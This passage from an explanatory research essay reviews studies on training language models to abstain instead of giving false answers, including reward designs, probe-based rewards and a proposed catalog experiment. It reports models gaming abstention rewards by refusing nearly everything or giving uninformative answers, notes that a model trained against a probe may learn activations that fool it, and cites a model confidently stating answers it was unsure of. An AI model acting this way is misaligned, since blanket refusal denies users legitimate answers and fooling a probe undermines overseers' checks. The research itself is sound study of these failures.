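The model had no web pages or filter during these tests, so they meet the main requirement of the tendency standard. The gain also carried over from the training questions, which came from real conversations with chatbots, to different questions in the tests, although the researchers did not deliberately exclude the test topics from training. The scores count all wrong answers together, so they don't show how many named something nonexistent. No wrong answer on GPQA could have done so, because the questions supplied every option.

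Chen and colleagues also told the model to make its best guess instead of abstaining. Its accuracy on PopQA was then almost the same before and after training, at 20.2% and 20.6%. Training had barely changed what the model knew. It had made the model more likely to decline, and an instruction to guess could still reverse that.

In long biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Reasoning and coding scores stayed about the same or improved.

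### When a model learns to decline everything

Chen and colleagues used a reward that a model could maximize by always answering "I don't know." To limit this, they started from a fully trained model and penalized it for moving too far from its original behavior. When the penalty was too weak, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers.

The loophole also appeared in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trained an agent that searches for information before answering. When reinforcement learning started from scratch, a reward of 0.05 for refusing led the agent to refuse 99.9% of the time. If a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one nothing, it should have refused only when its chance of being right was below 5%.

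*KARL* (2026) offers an explanation for a similar collapse when the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. In this kind of training, the model usually writes several answers to each question, and those that score above the group's average become more likely. If six of eight answers are wrong and two are abstentions, the average is −0.75, so training reinforces the abstentions. Early on, many groups contain no correct answer, so the model can learn to abstain before it learns which questions it could get right.

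Removing the reward for abstention causes the opposite problem. When *KARL* rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose, but abstention soon fell to zero.

In another test in *To Answer or to Abstain*, the researchers trained the agent to imitate example answers, which had a milder effect than a reward. When 10% of the examples were refusals, the agent refused 10.9% of questions, and its accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 53.0% when the examples contained no refusals. Wrong answers therefore fell from 47% to about 37%. The researchers count this approach as a failure because the refusal rate leveled off at 10% to 13% however many refusals the examples contained, but the agent lost very few correct answers relative to the number of errors it avoided.

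### Training against an internal probe

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to supply the reward for training Gemma 3 12B. As the model wrote a long answer, one pair of probes flagged claims that were probably false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and further probes scored the retractions and corrections. Using these scores as the reward was much cheaper than having another model use the web to check every claim.

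The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but most of that depended on the probes still running. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it made the rest of the answer more cautious, which accounted for 35 points of the reduction. The corrections themselves accounted for another 13 points. With the probes switched off, the retrained model made only 10% fewer false claims than the original.

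Only that 10% counts towards the tendency standard. The model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the 10% did not come from saying less. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell slightly, from 69.2% to 67.2%. The researchers did not report an abstention rate for these answers. The test questions were of the same kind as the training questions, so the result provides little evidence about new topics.

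A model trained against a probe may learn to produce activations that fool the probe. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. A separate model with web search also found fewer false claims, so the improvement was not just a change in the probes' scores.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives much stronger evidence than the one by Prasad and colleagues that training can change the tendency. Chen and colleagues trained directly for abstention, while Prasad and colleagues mainly trained the model to repair claims a probe had already flagged.

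### Recent leading models

Among recent commercial models, greater knowledge doesn't guarantee more abstention. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall in a test by Artificial Analysis, but 15th on a measure of how often a model declines to answer or admits ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer.

Both rankings can be true because the second concerns only what a model does when it can't answer correctly. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 30 wrongly and declines 10, while another gets 20 right, answers 40 wrongly and declines 40. The first makes fewer errors but is worse by the tendency standard, because it gives a wrong answer to 75% of the questions it doesn't get right, compared with 50% for the second.

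Newer versions of a model don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. This resembles how the smaller models can register that a name is unfamiliar and still answer.

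These comparisons count wrong answers of every kind, so they don't measure how often models fabricate. Counts of invented names come mostly from narrower tests, such as the legal drafting tasks on which GPT-5.1 produced more bad citations than 2024 versions of GPT-4o.

### Training under an allowed list and then removing it

None of these training experiments used an allowed list. In the closest parallel, Prasad and colleagues switched off the probes, and most of the improvement disappeared. For recommenders trained with the scope-mask loss, which ignores forbidden tokens, the effect of removing the mask is still only a prediction.

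Researchers could settle this by training two copies of one model on the same catalog, one with the ordinary loss and one with the masked loss. They could train a third copy with the mask and also reward it for declining when nothing on the list fits. They would then rerun all three copies and the original model without the restriction.

The questions should cover the training catalog, a second catalog that no copy trained on, and items that don't exist. Questions about the second catalog would show whether a copy had only memorized the titles in the first. To reliably detect a drop in fabrications from 30% to 25%, the researchers would need about 1,250 questions per model, or fewer if they compared the models question by question.

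Researchers should also measure the feasible mass, the share of probability on allowed tokens, before and after training. If it rose only for the first catalog, the model would have learned that catalog's names without becoming more cautious. A familiarity probe would test for a possible side effect, that a model trained with a mask to prevent mistakes might fabricate more than the original once the mask is removed. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that training a model on facts it doesn't know can make it hallucinate more, and a large catalog would train it on thousands of unfamiliar names.
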